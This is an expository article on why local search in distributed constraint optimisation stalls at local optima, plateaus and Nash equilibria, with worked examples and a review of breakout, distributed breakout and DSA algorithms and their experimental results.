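# Why local search gets stuck in distributed constraint optimisation: local optima, plateaus and Nash equilibria

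## Distributed constraint optimisation and how agents get stuck

Distributed constraint optimisation models joint decisions in which several agents (programs, robots, sensors) each control one part and must together minimise the combined cost. Yeoh and Yokoo (2012), in *Distributed Problem Solving*, introduce the field with the example of wireless access points that choose broadcast channels. Two access points with overlapping ranges interfere if they pick the same channel, and some channels suffer more outside noise than others. Researchers have also used the model for meeting schedules, sensor networks and power grids. Zilberstein, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Constraint Optimization via Online Learning and Iterative Pricing*, apply it to constellations of hundreds of satellites that must divide up tens of thousands of requests to observe places on the ground.

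A central server could in principle collect all the data and solve the problem. Yeoh and Yokoo give reasons against this: the data may have to travel many hops across the network, separate parts of the problem could be solved in parallel, and everything stops if the server fails. Privacy is another reason, since people may not want to hand their calendars to one machine.

### The model

A distributed constraint optimisation problem, or DCOP, has agents, variables, domains and constraints. Most of the literature gives each agent exactly one variable, so that "agent 3" and "variable 3" mean the same thing. Agent $i$ picks a value $x_i$ from a finite domain $D_i$. Some pairs of agents share a constraint, which is a table $f_{ij}$ giving a cost of zero or more to every combination of their two values. Agents that share a constraint are neighbours. An assignment $x$ fixes one value for every variable,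 and its total cost is the sum over all constraints:

$$F(x) = \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

The task is to find an assignment with the smallest $F$. Fioretto, Pontelli and Yeoh (2016), in *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications*, define a more general model that allows several variables per agent, constraints over more than two variables, and a special mark for forbidden combinations. Many papers maximise rewards instead of minimising costs, but the problem is essentially the same.

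*An Asynchronous Complete Method for Distributed Constraint Optimization* (Modi, Shen and colleagues, 2003) gives one of the early definitions of the problem, with a small example. Four agents each choose 0 or 1, and constraints link agents 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, and 2 and 4. Each constraint has a cost of 1 if both agents choose 0, 0 if both choose 1, and 2 if they choose differently. The total cost is 4 if all the agents choose 0, but if they all choose 1 it falls to the optimum of 0.

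Each agent sees only a small part of this. Under the usual assumptions, which Fioretto and colleagues list, an agent knows the tables of its own constraints and the domains of its neighbours, and it can exchange messages only with its neighbours. From those messages it learns their current values and can then calculate its local cost, the sum over the constraints it takes part in. Agent 4 in the example knows one table and one neighbour. It never learns agent 1's value, or that agents 1 and 3 share a constraint.

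### Why agents search locally

Finding an optimal assignment is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Colouring a map with three colours is a special case. If every pair of adjacent regions with the same colour has a cost of 1, an assignment with a total cost of 0 exists exactly when the map has a proper three-colouring.

Complete algorithms guarantee the optimum, but they can require very many messages or very large ones. Adopt, the algorithm of Modi and colleagues, keeps each agent's memory small, but the number of messages can grow as $d^n$ for $n$ agents with $d$ values each. For fifty agents with three values each, $d^n$ is about $7 \times 10^{23}$. DPOP, another complete algorithm, needs only about as many messages as there are agents, but a single message can have up to $d^{w}$ entries, where the induced width $w$ measures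 how many other variables an agent must account for at once when the algorithm eliminates variables one by one. With ten values and an induced width of 12, a message can have a trillion entries.

These are worst cases, and some network structures make the problem much easier. On a network without cycles, the induced width is 1 and DPOP is efficient. Modi and colleagues found that Adopt could efficiently guarantee the optimum on large problems with sparse constraint networks. The difficulty arises in networks that are both large and dense, such as those for satellite constellations in which many satellites can see the same targets.

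Local search does not guarantee an optimal solution. The agents start from some assignment, often a random one, and then proceed in rounds. *Explorative Anytime Local Search for Distributed Constraint Optimization* (Zivan, Okamoto and Peled) describes a round, or "step", as follows. Every agent sends its current value to all its neighbours and receives theirs. It then works out which of its own values would give the lowest local cost if the neighbours kept theirs, and decides whether to switch. An agent with six neighbours and ten values looks up sixty table entries per round, however many other agents there are.

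This works at all because of a simple fact about sums. Suppose agent $i$ alone changes from $x_i$ to $x_i'$, and write $x_{-i}$ for everybody else's values. Every constraint that does not involve agent $i$ cancels, so with $N(i)$ for the neighbours of $i$,

$$F(x_i', x_{-i}) - F(x_i, x_{-i}) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \big[ f_{ij}(x_i', x_j) - f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) \big]$$

When a single agent changes its value, its local cost and the total cost change by the same amount. An agent can therefore reduce the total cost by reducing its local cost, without knowing the rest of the problem. If agents move one at a time and make only improving moves, the total cost falls with each move, so no assignment can occur twice. Since there are finitely many assignments, the search must stop.

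Greedy local search stops at a local optimum, an assignment whose total cost no agent can lower by changing only its own value. In game theory this is a pure Nash equilibrium. It need not be a good assignment, and *GDBA Revisited* (Deng, Wang and An, 2025) describes local search for DCOPs as often converging to poor local optima because it is greedy.

### The smallest trap

Two agents and two values are enough. Pearce, Maheswaran and Tambe, in *DCOP Games for Multi-agent Coordination*, have two people's assistants schedule a meeting at either 7:00 in the morning or 1:00 in the afternoon. Their rewards are 1 if both choose 7:00, 10 if both choose 1:00, and −100 if the two choices differ. Subtracting each reward from 10 turns these into costs:

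| | Second agent: 7:00 | Second agent: 1:00 |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent: 7:00** | 9 | 110 |
| **First agent: 1:00** | 110 | 0 |

Suppose both agents start at 7:00. If either agent switched alone, the cost would rise from 9 to 110, so neither switches and the meeting never moves. They would reach the optimum if they both switched at the same time.

The agents stay at 7:00 because each one picks the best response to its neighbour's current value, and the best response to 7:00 is 7:00. This happens even though neither lacks information. The problem has only one constraint, so both agents can see all of it, and either could read from the table that 1:00 is best for both.

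Sometimes more agents must move together. Modi and colleagues used their four-agent example to illustrate a definition, but agents can also get stuck at its all-zeros assignment. The total there is 4, and a single change raises it to 5 if agent 4 makes it, to 6 for agent 1 or agent 3, and to 7 for agent 2. No pair of agents can do better than 5 by changing together. The total falls only if agents 1, 2 and 3 all switch to 1 together, which brings it to 2. Agent 4 can then bring it to its minimum by switching alone.

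### Four agents on a path

A slightly different example shows that agents can get stuck in more than one way. Four agents form a path, 1–2–3–4, and each chooses black (B) or white (W). Each edge has a weight, which is the penalty if the two agents it joins choose the same colour. Alternating colours incur no penalty, so (B,W,B,W) and (W,B,W,B) are optimal whatever the weights.

Now take the assignment (B,W,W,B), in which only the middle edge has matching ends. With weights 3, 1, 3 along the path it costs 1, and with weights 1, 1, 1 it also costs 1. Here is every single-agent move from it:

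| Agent that changes | New assignment | Total cost, weights 3, 1, 3 | Total cost, weights 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | (B,W,W,B) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (W,W,W,B) | 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| 2 | (B,B,W,B) | 3 + 0 + 0 = 3 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 |
| 3 | (B,W,B,B) | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 4 | (B,W,W,W) | 0 + 1 + 3 = 4 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |

With weights 3, 1 and 3, any change by a single agent raises the cost, so the assignment is a strict local optimum. To reach a cost of 0, agents 1 and 2 or agents 3 and 4 must change together.

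With equal weights, (B,W,W,B) is still a local optimum because no single move lowers the cost, but agents 2 and 3 can each make a sideways move, which leaves the cost unchanged. If agent 2 does so, the conflict shifts from the middle edge to the edge between agents 1 and 2. Agent 1, whose only neighbour is agent 2, can then remove the conflict by switching to white. The assignments (B,B,W,B), (B,W,W,B) and (B,W,B,B) form a plateau, a set of assignments of equal cost linked by single-agent moves. The first and last are exits, because a single move from either lowers the cost.

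*Distributed Breakout Revisited* (Zhang and Wittenburg, 2002) likewise describes conflicts on chains as things that agents push along until they reach an end. It also points out that conventional local search can fail even on a chain, which can be coloured correctly in a single pass. In the 3, 1, 3 path, the heavy edges on either side keep the conflict in the middle.

A plateau can also lack exits. One example adds a fifth agent to the end of the path and uses weights 3, 1, 1, 3. In (B,W,W,B,W), the only conflict is on the second edge, at cost 1. If agent 3 changes colour, the conflict moves to the third edge at the same cost, giving (B,W,B,B,W). Every other single move from either assignment raises the total to at least 3. The agents could alternate between these two assignments forever, although the optimum is still 0.

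Frank, Cheeseman and Stutz, in *When Gravity Fails*, measured how common plateaus with and without exits are. They used random 3-SAT problems, where the task is to find true/false values that satisfy a list of three-part clauses and the cost is the number of unsatisfied clauses. They ran a greedy search until it reached a chosen cost, then used a second program to map the whole plateau around that point. With 100 variables, about 85% of the plateaus with one unsatisfied clause had no exit. For problems with 430 clauses, the median size of these closed plateaus was 48 assignments, but 35 of the 900 had more than a thousand. Plateaus with exits tended to be much larger, and a small fraction of them had so few exits that a search could wander for a long time before finding one.

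Frank and colleagues call a whole closed plateau a local minimum, whereas a local optimum here is a single assignment, which may well have an exit two moves away. The numbers also do not carry over directly to DCOPs, because satisfiability costs are small whole numbers, which makes ties very common. They thought plateaus unlikely where costs are real numbers, so a DCOP with widely varying costs should have few ties and mostly strict local optima.

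With some luck, sideways moves are enough to escape a plateau that has an exit, but they don't help at a strict local optimum. For the harder cases, researchers have tried raising the cost of violated constraints until the assignment is no longer a local optimum (breakout), letting small groups of agents change together, accepting worse moves at random (noise), restarting from a fresh assignment, and having agents learn from regret over values they did not choose in earlier rounds.

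### What distribution makes harder

All of this could happen to a single program searching on one computer. Spreading the search over many agents adds difficulties of its own.

No agent sees the total cost. In the 3, 1, 3 path at (B,W,W,B), agents 1 and 4 have local costs of 0, so they see no reason to switch, yet every two-change route to the optimum needs one of them to do so. A central program would also remember the best assignment it had found. Distributed agents cannot easily do this because, as Zivan and colleagues note, no agent knows when the group has reached a good assignment. If the algorithm sometimes accepts worse moves, the agents can reach the optimum and then leave it.

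The equation above no longer applies when neighbours move at the same time. Suppose the first meeting agent is at 7:00 and the second at 1:00, at a cost of 110. Each can improve a lot by switching to the other's time, but if both switch in the same round, they swap times and the cost stays at 110. They can go on swapping indefinitely. On the path with equal weights, agents 2 and 3 each have a sideways move that would leave the cost unchanged if made alone, but if both make it, the result is (B,B,B,B), with a cost of 3.

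Agents that share no constraint can safely move at the same time, because their changes in cost add up. For neighbours, one remedy is to let only the agent with the largest improvement in its neighbourhood move, with a fixed priority to break ties. In the meeting problem the first agent would gain 110 and the second 101, so only the first moves, to 1:00, and the pair reaches the optimum. This rule requires a second exchange of messages in every round so that agents can compare their gains. Another remedy needs fewer messages. Each agent moves only with some probability, to make it less likely that neighbours move at the same time.

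Finally, no rule that uses only an agent's own tables and its neighbours' current values can tell whether a local optimum is also global. Removing agent 4 from the path with weights 3, 1, 3 and joining agent 3 to agent 1 with weight 3 gives a triangle. Two colours cannot alternate around a triangle, so at least one edge must have matching ends, and the lowest possible cost is 1. The assignment (B,W,W) has this cost, so it is a global optimum. Agents 2 and 3 each have a black neighbour across an edge of weight 3 and a white neighbour across an edge of weight 1. They had the same information when they were stuck in the path's local optimum, except that agent 3's black neighbour was agent 4 instead of agent 1.

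Agents cannot tell a local optimum from a global one by exchanging gains, since in both cases every agent reports that it has nothing to gain. Pearce and colleagues say the breakout method does not carry over directly to DCOPs because agents lack "global knowledge of solution quality". The method was developed for constraint satisfaction, where every constraint is either met or violated and a solution meets them all. If a solution exists, an agent with a violated constraint therefore knows that the search is not over.

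## Breakout from 1993: raising the cost of violated constraints

At a local optimum, no agent can gain by moving alone unless the costs change. Morris (1993), in *The Breakout Method for Escaping from Local Minima*, proposed raising the cost of violated constraints. Morris designed the method for constraint satisfaction by a single program with access to the whole problem.

Every constraint starts with a weight of 1, and the program tries to reduce the total weight of the violated constraints. *Using the Breakout Algorithm to Identify Hard and Unsolvable Subproblems* (Eisenberg and Faltings, 2003) describes a loop in which the program repeatedly makes the single-variable change that lowers this total most. If no such change would lower the total and some constraints are still violated, the program is stuck. It then performs the breakout, adding 1 to the weight of every constraint violated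 at that moment, and looks for an improvement again.

To see why this dislodges the program, let $V(x)$ be the set of constraints that assignment $x$ violates and $W(x)$ their total weight. Let $y$ differ from $x$ in one variable. A breakout at $x$ adds $|V(x)|$ to the cost of $x$, but it adds to the cost of $y$ only the number of constraints that $x$ and $y$ both violate. With $W'$ for the total after the breakout,

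$$W'(y) - W'(x) = W(y) - W(x) - |V(x) \setminus V(y)|$$

The last term counts the constraints that $x$ violates and $y$ satisfies. If $y$ repairs at least one of them, every breakout narrows the gap by at least 1, so when the gap is $g$, $y$ scores better than $x$ after at most $g+1$ breakouts. In a colouring problem such a $y$ always exists, because recolouring either end of a clash repairs it.

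This shows only that the program leaves $x$. It may reach another local optimum, or return to $x$ once other weights have grown. Morris reported that breakout almost always found a solution in practice if there was one, but the only version he could prove always does so is an idealised, slower one.

The weights also show which constraints are hard to satisfy, since each one counts how often the search got stuck with that constraint violated. Eisenberg and Faltings used this to find parts of a problem that have no solution. If $q$ constraints cannot all hold together, every breakout raises the weight of at least one of them, so after $m$ breakouts their weights add up to at least $m+q$. In one two-colouring problem with 14 constraints, they ran 100 breakouts and found only one set of three constraints whose weights added up to at least 103. These constraints formed a triangle, which cannot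 be coloured with two colours. A solvable set can also pass this test by chance, so they confirmed each candidate with an exhaustive search. Somebody also has to add up weights from different parts of the problem.

### Distributed breakout

Yokoo and Hirayama (1996), in *Distributed Breakout Algorithm for Solving Distributed Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, adapted the method to agents that see only their neighbours. They faced two difficulties. Neighbours that move at the same time can swap back and forth forever, as the two meeting agents did, and no agent can see whether the group as a whole is stuck. In their algorithm, the agents start from random values and repeat four steps:

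1. Each agent sends its current value to its neighbours.
2. Once it has all its neighbours' values, it calculates how much it could lower its weighted local cost by changing its own value. It sends this gain to its neighbours, or 0 if it can gain nothing.
3. If its gain is positive and no neighbour has a larger one, it changes its value. Ties go to the agent whose name comes first in the alphabet.
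4. If it has a violated constraint, and neither it nor any neighbour has a positive gain, it adds 1 to the weight of each of its violated constraints.

Step 3 keeps neighbours from moving in the same round, so every round in which an agent moves lowers the total weight of the violated constraints, provided that the two agents sharing each constraint give it the same weight.

The worked example has six agents and two colours. Agents 1, 2 and 3 form one row, with agents 6, 5 and 4 beneath them, and agents next to each other in a row or column must have different colours. Both rows start as white, black, white, so every agent clashes with the one above or below it, and none can gain by switching. All six agents therefore raise the weight of their clash to 2. Agents 1, 3, 4 and 6 could now each gain 1 by switching. Agents 1 and 3 win the ties and turn black, which leaves agent 2 black with three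 black neighbours. Agent 2 then gains 4 by turning white, and every constraint is met.

The agents also need to detect when they have finished. Each one keeps a counter, and a value of $d$ means that all agents within $d$ links have met all their constraints. An agent with a violated constraint resets its counter to zero. If an agent and its neighbours have no violations, it sets its counter to the lowest of their counters plus 1. Once a counter reaches the greatest distance between any two agents, or a known upper bound on it, that agent can announce a solution. If the lowest possible cost is above zero, some constraint is always violated, so no counter ever reaches that value.

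### Quasi-local minima

Step 4 uses a weaker test than Morris's. An agent is in a quasi-local minimum when it has a violated constraint and neither it nor any of its neighbours can improve. If the whole group is at a local optimum, every agent with a violated constraint is in a quasi-local minimum. But an agent can also be in one while another agent two links away still has an improving move.

The same six agents can show this if agents 1, 3 and 6 are white and agents 2, 4 and 5 are black. Agent 1 clashes with agent 6, and switching would make it clash with agent 2 instead. Agents 2 and 6 have nothing to gain by switching either, so agent 1 treats itself as stuck and raises the weight of its clash. But agent 5 has two black neighbours and one white one, so it can gain 1 by turning white. Agent 6 can then turn black and complete the solution, so greedy search would have solved this problem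 without any breakout.

The false alarm did no harm here. In general, though, a false alarm changes the costs before the agents have used up the improvements available under the old ones, and the search may then follow weights that reflect no real obstacle. To measure this harm, Yokoo and Hirayama built a second version in which every agent broadcasts to all the others and raises weights only at a true local minimum.

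### Breakout on the four-agent path

Breakout needs a definition of a violated constraint. For arbitrary cost tables there are several to choose from, as *Distributed Breakout* (Okamoto, Zivan and Nahon, 2016) explains, and Deng and colleagues were still reworking the rules in 2025. In the path from the previous section, the four agents start at (B,W,W,B), and matching colours cost 3, 1 and 3 on the three edges. The obvious choice here is to count matching colours as a violation, and each breakout adds 1 to their cost on that edge.

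Only the middle edge has matching ends. If agent 2 switches to black, it removes that clash but creates one with agent 1 at a cost of 3:

| Breakouts so far | Cost of the clash on the middle edge | Change in effective cost if agent 2 switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 − 1 = +2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 − 2 = +1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 − 4 = −1 |

After three breakouts, agents 2 and 3 can each gain 1. Agent 2 wins the tie and turns black. This move lowers the effective cost from 4 to 3 but raises the original cost from 1 to 3, so greedy search would never make it. Agent 1 now clashes with agent 2 and gains 3 by turning white, which gives (W,B,W,B) at a cost of 0.

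With weights of 1 on every edge, a single breakout is enough. Breakout also solves the five-agent path with weights 3, 1, 1, 3, where sideways moves only shift the clash between the two middle edges. Agent 3 moves the clash back and forth as breakouts raise the weights of both edges, and after five breakouts the second edge has weight 4. Agent 2 then moves the clash to the first edge, which still has weight 3, and agent 1 removes it.

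Breakout does worse on the triangle with the same weights, 3, 1 and 3. The assignment (B,W,W) is already optimal, at a cost of 1, but agents 2 and 3 raise the cost of their clash just as they do on the path. After three breakouts agent 2 moves, and the cost under the original weights rises to 3. Since one edge must always clash, the agents keep raising weights and moving for as long as the algorithm runs.

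### The 1996 experiments

Yokoo and Hirayama tested the algorithm on random colouring problems known to have solutions. For each size they generated ten problems and started each from ten random assignments. They counted exchanges. In one exchange, every agent reads its messages, computes and sends new ones, so a round of distributed breakout takes two exchanges.

They compared it with two of their earlier algorithms. Asynchronous weak-commitment search is a complete method in which agents change their priority order during the search. In hill climbing with coalitions, stuck agents form a group and choose their values together, and the search restarts if a group grows beyond five agents.

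The hardest problems had 2.7 constraints per agent with three colours, or 4.7 with four. The table gives the average number of exchanges, with the share of runs solved in brackets where it was below 100%. A run that reached the limit (10,000 exchanges for three colours and 40,000 for four) counted as taking only that many, so the averages for the less successful algorithms are too low.

| Colours and agents | Distributed breakout | Breakout with broadcasting | Weak-commitment search | Coalitions |
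|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 colours, 90 agents | 517 | 397 | 1,870 (97%) | 5,306 (66%) |
| 3 colours, 120 agents | 866 | 693 | 6,428 (65%) | 7,788 (37%) |
| 3 colours, 150 agents | 1,176 | 688 | 8,250 (29%) | 8,874 (19%) |
| 4 colours, 60 agents | 591 | 497 | 1,734 | 19,954 (61%) |
| 4 colours, 90 agents | 1,176 | 692 | 14,897 (83%) | 32,924 (26%) |
| 4 colours, 120 agents | 2,218 | 1,617 | 34,772 (25%) | 38,028 (9%) |

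Distributed breakout solved all of these problems, and on the largest it was more than fifteen times as fast as weak-commitment search. On easier problems, weak-commitment search was faster. With 150 agents and two constraints per agent, it needed 159 exchanges and breakout needed 279. On very dense networks, it needed 10 and breakout needed 35. Yokoo and Hirayama concluded that comparing gains is not worth the time it takes when the problem is easy.

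False detection increased the number of exchanges on the hard problems. Yokoo and Hirayama quote 40% more than the broadcasting version for 120 agents and four colours, but the difference was 71% for 150 agents and three colours. They considered this acceptable because broadcasting took more than ten times as many messages. On the sparse problems, false detection reduced the number of exchanges from 345 to 279. Their explanation is that on a sparse network a distant agent's improvement rarely frees a stuck agent, so waiting for it only delays the breakout.

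Weak-commitment search always finds a solution eventually if one exists, whereas distributed breakout can fall into an infinite loop. But Hirayama and Yokoo (2002) point out in *Local Search for Distributed SAT with Complex Local Problems* that weak-commitment search gets this guarantee by recording forbidden combinations of values as it discovers them, and that hard problems can produce a huge number of these. A breakout agent needs little memory because it stores little more than its own constraints and their weights.

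### Trees and rings

Zhang and Wittenburg worked out which networks can cause the infinite loop. They proved that on a network without cycles, distributed breakout always solves a colouring problem that has a solution, in $O(n^2)$ steps for $n$ agents, where each agent can change its value at most once per step.

The argument starts from a path on which every weight is 1 and every agent has at least two colours. The edge at the end of the path never gains weight, because the end agent has no other neighbour and can always switch. The next edge can reach a weight of at most 2, because it is then heavier than the end edge, so the agent between them pushes any clash outward and the end agent removes it. By the same reasoning, the $k$-th edge from an end never goes above $k$, so no weight exceeds about $n/2$. A clash cannot return to an agent unless some weight has gone up first, since on a path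 it would have to come back the way it went. So there are at most about $n$ steps between one raise and the next, and the total is at most $n^2$.

In trees, the weight of an edge is similarly limited by the number of agents on its smaller side. If some agents have only one permitted colour, there may be no solution, and the agents can conclude this when a weight exceeds $n$. In practice the bound is loose. In random trials on chains of up to 100 agents, the number of steps grew almost in proportion to the chain's length and was lowest when the agents near the ends had priority in ties.

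The guarantee does not hold on networks with cycles. The counterexample is a ring of eight agents with two colours, which has a proper colouring because eight is even. Two edges on opposite sides of the ring clash, and all weights are 1. An agent on a clashing edge gains nothing by switching colour, because this only moves the clash to the agent's other edge. The agents therefore raise the weights of both clashing edges to 2, one agent on each of these edges switches, and each clash moves along by one edge. Each clash now has an edge of weight 2 behind it and an edge of weight 1 ahead, so it moves forward again after the next breakout.

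The two clashes never meet, because they travel in the same direction at the same speed. If they did meet, the agent between them could remove both by switching once. When each has covered half the ring, all eight edges have a weight of 2. The weights are equal, as they were at the start, so the breakouts have given the agents no reason to prefer one assignment over another.

From then on the identifiers break the ties, so they determine which way the clashes move. Suppose the identifiers around the ring are 1, 3, 5, 7, 2, 4, 6, 8 (Zhang and Wittenburg number theirs differently), with clashes between 1 and 3 and between 2 and 4. Each agent then has the opposite colour to the agent directly across the ring. Opposite edges have the same weight, and if an agent wins a tie against its neighbour, the agent across from it wins the corresponding tie. Opposite agents therefore always switch in the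 same round, and their colours stay different. In a proper colouring they would have the same colour, because they are four links apart, so the search never reaches a solution.

Zhang and Wittenburg tried two ways of adding randomness, so that clashes would move at different speeds. In the weak version, neighbours with equal gains each move with some probability, so one, both or neither may move. The strong version still moves the agent with the largest gain, but an agent with a smaller positive gain may also move, with some probability. Neither version needs identifiers.

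They coloured the eight-agent ring 10,000 times with random identifiers and starting colours. The original algorithm was still running after 100,000 steps in 15% of the trials, and solved the rest in five steps on average. Both randomised versions solved every trial, but took almost twice as many steps. The randomised versions also solved all 1,000 trials that began from the counterexample's starting position. The failure rate of the original algorithm fell as the rings got larger.

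On larger grids, random graphs and trees, the randomised versions performed about as well as the original when Zhang and Wittenburg chose the probabilities well. On random graphs with 400 agents and an average of eight neighbours, a high probability made the strong version much worse, because too many neighbours moved at once. The weak version was not very sensitive to its probability there, and they thought it the better alternative in many cases.

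### Agreeing on weights, and letting them fade

Another weakness of the 1996 algorithm is that two agents can give different weights to the constraint they share, as the six-agent colouring from the discussion of quasi-local minima shows. Agent 1 raised the weight of its clash with agent 6 because neither it nor its neighbours could improve. Agent 6 did not, because its neighbour agent 5 could improve. The constraint then weighed 2 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 6, so agent 1 would gain 1 by switching according to its own weights, but nothing according to agent 6's. When the weights differ, the change in an agent's local cost no longer equals the change in any shared total, and a move that looks like an improvement to one agent may not be one for the group.

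Okamoto and colleagues note that the revised algorithm in Hirayama and Yokoo's *The distributed breakout algorithms* (2005) no longer allowed neighbours to hold different weights for a constraint. Hirayama and Yokoo had already moved in this direction in 2002 with Multi-DB, a version for satisfiability problems in which each agent controls several variables. When a Multi-DB agent raises the weight of a clause it shares with others, it sends them the new weight along with its values. Multi-DB also restarts from random values if it has not found a solution after a fixed number of rounds.

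Sharing weights does not stop them from growing. A constraint that was hard to satisfy early in the search keeps its high weight long after the agents have moved to another part of the search space. *DisBO-wd*, by Basharu, Arana and Ahriz, lets weights decay. It builds on DisBO, an algorithm for agents with several variables each, from Eisenberg's doctoral thesis. DisBO raised weights only at true local optima. To detect these, agents needed a third exchange in every round, passing status messages on until everyone knew the state of the whole network.

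DisBO-wd has no such test. The agents update every weight in every round, whether or not they are stuck:

$$w_t = 0.99\,w_{t-1} + 8 \quad \text{if the constraint is violated}$$

$$w_t = \max(0.99\,w_{t-1},\ 1) \quad \text{if it is met}$$

The weight of a constraint that stays violated approaches 800 but never exceeds it, because at 800 the 1% decay cancels the increase of 8. Once the agents satisfy the constraint, its weight halves about every 69 rounds. Basharu and colleagues took the idea from Jeremy Frank's work on satisfiability and picked the two constants after trying 32 combinations on random problems. They describe the choice of 8 as somewhat arbitrary, because several settings did about equally well.

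On hard three-colouring problems with 150 variables, DisBO solved 78 out of 100 and DisBO-wd solved all of them. The median number of exchanges fell from 4,929 to 2,086. Dropping one exchange in three explains only part of this, because the median fell by more than half. It isn't clear how much of the rest came from the weight decay, because Basharu and colleagues also replaced the fixed tie-breaking order with random numbers. That change could help by itself, as the ring shows.

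On satisfiability problems with 100 variables split among 2 agents, DisBO-wd and Multi-DB needed similar numbers of exchanges on average, 923 and 886. With 20 agents, DisBO-wd needed 993 and Multi-DB needed 3,480. The Multi-DB figures came from its developers' published runs, which divided the variables among agents differently, so the comparison is rough. On random constraint problems with 200 variables, DisBO-wd solved only 57% to 65% within its limit, depending on the number of agents.

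## Plateaus and sideways moves: the distributed stochastic algorithm

The distributed stochastic algorithm (DSA) keeps the costs fixed and relies on sideways moves to get off a plateau, whereas breakout changes the costs until a stuck agent can improve by moving. DSA agents store no weights and never compare gains. They start from random values. In each round, as is usual in local search, each agent learns its neighbours' values and finds its best reply, the value with the lowest cost given theirs. If the best reply improves on its current value, the agent switches with probability $p$. Otherwise it keeps its value.

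Every agent uses the same $p$. This usually keeps neighbours from moving together, and a round takes one exchange of messages instead of breakout's two. Zivan and colleagues add that if something else keeps the agents' rounds in step, an agent needs to send a message only when it changes its value.

### When an agent may move sideways

The variants of DSA differ in what an agent does when its best alternative costs exactly as much as its current value.

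| Variant | The alternative is cheaper | Equal cost, and the agent has a violated constraint | Equal cost, and all its constraints are met |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA-A | switches with probability $p$ | stays | stays |
| DSA-B | switches with probability $p$ | switches with probability $p$ | stays |
| DSA-C | switches with probability $p$ | switches with probability $p$ | switches with probability $p$ |

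DSA-A stops at any local optimum, even if a single sideways move would lead to an exit. DSA-B can cross a plateau if only agents with violated constraints need to move. DSA-C can also use routes on which an agent with no violated constraints must change its value to make way for another.

In two-colour problems with equal weights, DSA-B and DSA-C behave identically. If an agent has no clash, all its neighbours have the other colour, so switching would make it clash with all of them. To move aside without creating a clash, an agent needs another value that none of its neighbours hold.

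A path of three agents shows how DSA-B and DSA-C differ. Agent 1 can only be red, agent 2 can be red or green, and agent 3 can be green or blue. A clash between agents 1 and 2 costs 1, and a clash between agents 2 and 3 costs 2. At (red, red, green) the total cost is 1. Agent 1 has no other colour, and agent 2 would raise the total to 2 by turning green. Agent 3 could turn blue without changing the total, but DSA-B doesn't allow this because agent 3 has no clash, so no agent ever moves. DSA-C does allow it, so agent 3 eventually turns blue, which lets agent 2 turn green and reduce the total to 0.

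DSA-C's extra freedom has a drawback, which Fitzpatrick and Meertens (2001) measured on an early relative of DSA in *Soft, Real-Time, Distributed Graph Coloring using Decentralized, Synchronous, Stochastic, Iterative-Repair, Anytime Algorithms*. The algorithm was meant for networks of cheap radio sensors, where colours represent time slots and edges join sensors that must not be active together. In the first version, every agent activates with a fixed probability and picks a random colour from those that clash least, much as in DSA-C. In the second, only agents with a clash may activate, as in DSA-B.

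The first version did badly on problems that should have been easy, those with far more colours than the graph needs. An agent then has many colours that clash with nobody, and it picks a new one almost every time it wakes. If two neighbours wake in the same round, they may pick the same one. The resulting level of conflict follows from a short calculation. Let $C$ be the number of colours and $c$ the share of edges that clash. Both ends of an edge wake with probability $p^2$ and then match by chance about $1/C$ of the time. If only one end wakes, it avoids the other's colour. If neither wakes, the edge stays as it was. In a steady state,

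$$c = \frac{p^2}{C} + (1-p)^2 c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{1}{C}\cdot\frac{p}{2-p}$$

In a random colouring, $1/C$ of the edges clash. The agents end up with about 18% of that many conflicts when $p = 0.3$, and about 82% when $p = 0.9$. Fitzpatrick and Meertens derived the same dependence on $p$, and it agreed well with their simulations. Their second version brought the conflicts to zero on these problems because its agents do not change a colouring that has no conflicts.

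They suspected that the second version might do worse when colours are scarce, because it forbids moves like agent 3's. In their experiments the two versions performed about equally well in that case, so such moves were either rare or helped little on their graphs.

### The four-agent path again

In the unweighted path from the opening example, the assignment (B,W,W,B) has cost 1. Under DSA-B or DSA-C, agents 2 and 3 each make a sideways move with probability $p$, so exactly one of them moves with probability $2p(1-p)$. If that is agent 2, the result is (B,B,W,B), and agent 1 can then remove the conflict.

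Both move with probability $p^2$, which gives (B,B,B,B) at a cost of 3. The average cost after the first round is therefore $1 + 2p^2$, or 1.32 for $p = 0.4$ and 2.28 for $p = 0.8$.

Agent 1 may also miss its chance. In (B,B,W,B) agent 2 still has a sideways move, back to white. If it moves and agent 1 does not, the conflict returns to the middle. If both move, all of the first three agents are white and the cost rises to 2. To see how this works out over time, one can treat each pattern of clashing edges as a state and calculate the chance of going from each state to every other. This gives the average number of rounds until the cost is 0:

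| $p$ | Exactly one inner agent moves first | Both move first | Average rounds to reach a cost of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 12.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 8.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 16.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 42.1 |

The chance that exactly one agent moves is 32% at both 0.2 and 0.8. In the other 68% of cases, the agents mostly both stay put at 0.2 and lose a round, whereas at 0.8 they mostly both move and have two new conflicts to repair.

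With $p = 1$ the agents never finish. From (B,B,B,B), every agent would do better with white, so all four switch to (W,W,W,W), then switch back. The cost stays at 3, twice the average for a random colouring.

### Thrashing

When agents keep changing their values without improving the solution, Fitzpatrick and Meertens call it thrashing. They ran the algorithm for 1,000 steps on a graph that needs four colours, with exactly four available. With $p = 0.9$ the result was worse than a random colouring. With lower $p$ the agents reached a good colouring fairly quickly, and for moderate $p$ only about 1.25% of the edges still joined nodes of the same colour at the end. They warn that on more complex graphs thrashing may begin at values of $p$ well below 0.9.

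In *Distributed stochastic search and distributed breakout* (2005), Zhang, Wang and colleagues modelled scheduling in sensor networks as graph colouring and varied how many agents acted in parallel, which in DSA means varying $p$. Solution quality held up until parallelism passed a critical value, then suddenly collapsed. They compared this to a phase transition, like water freezing.

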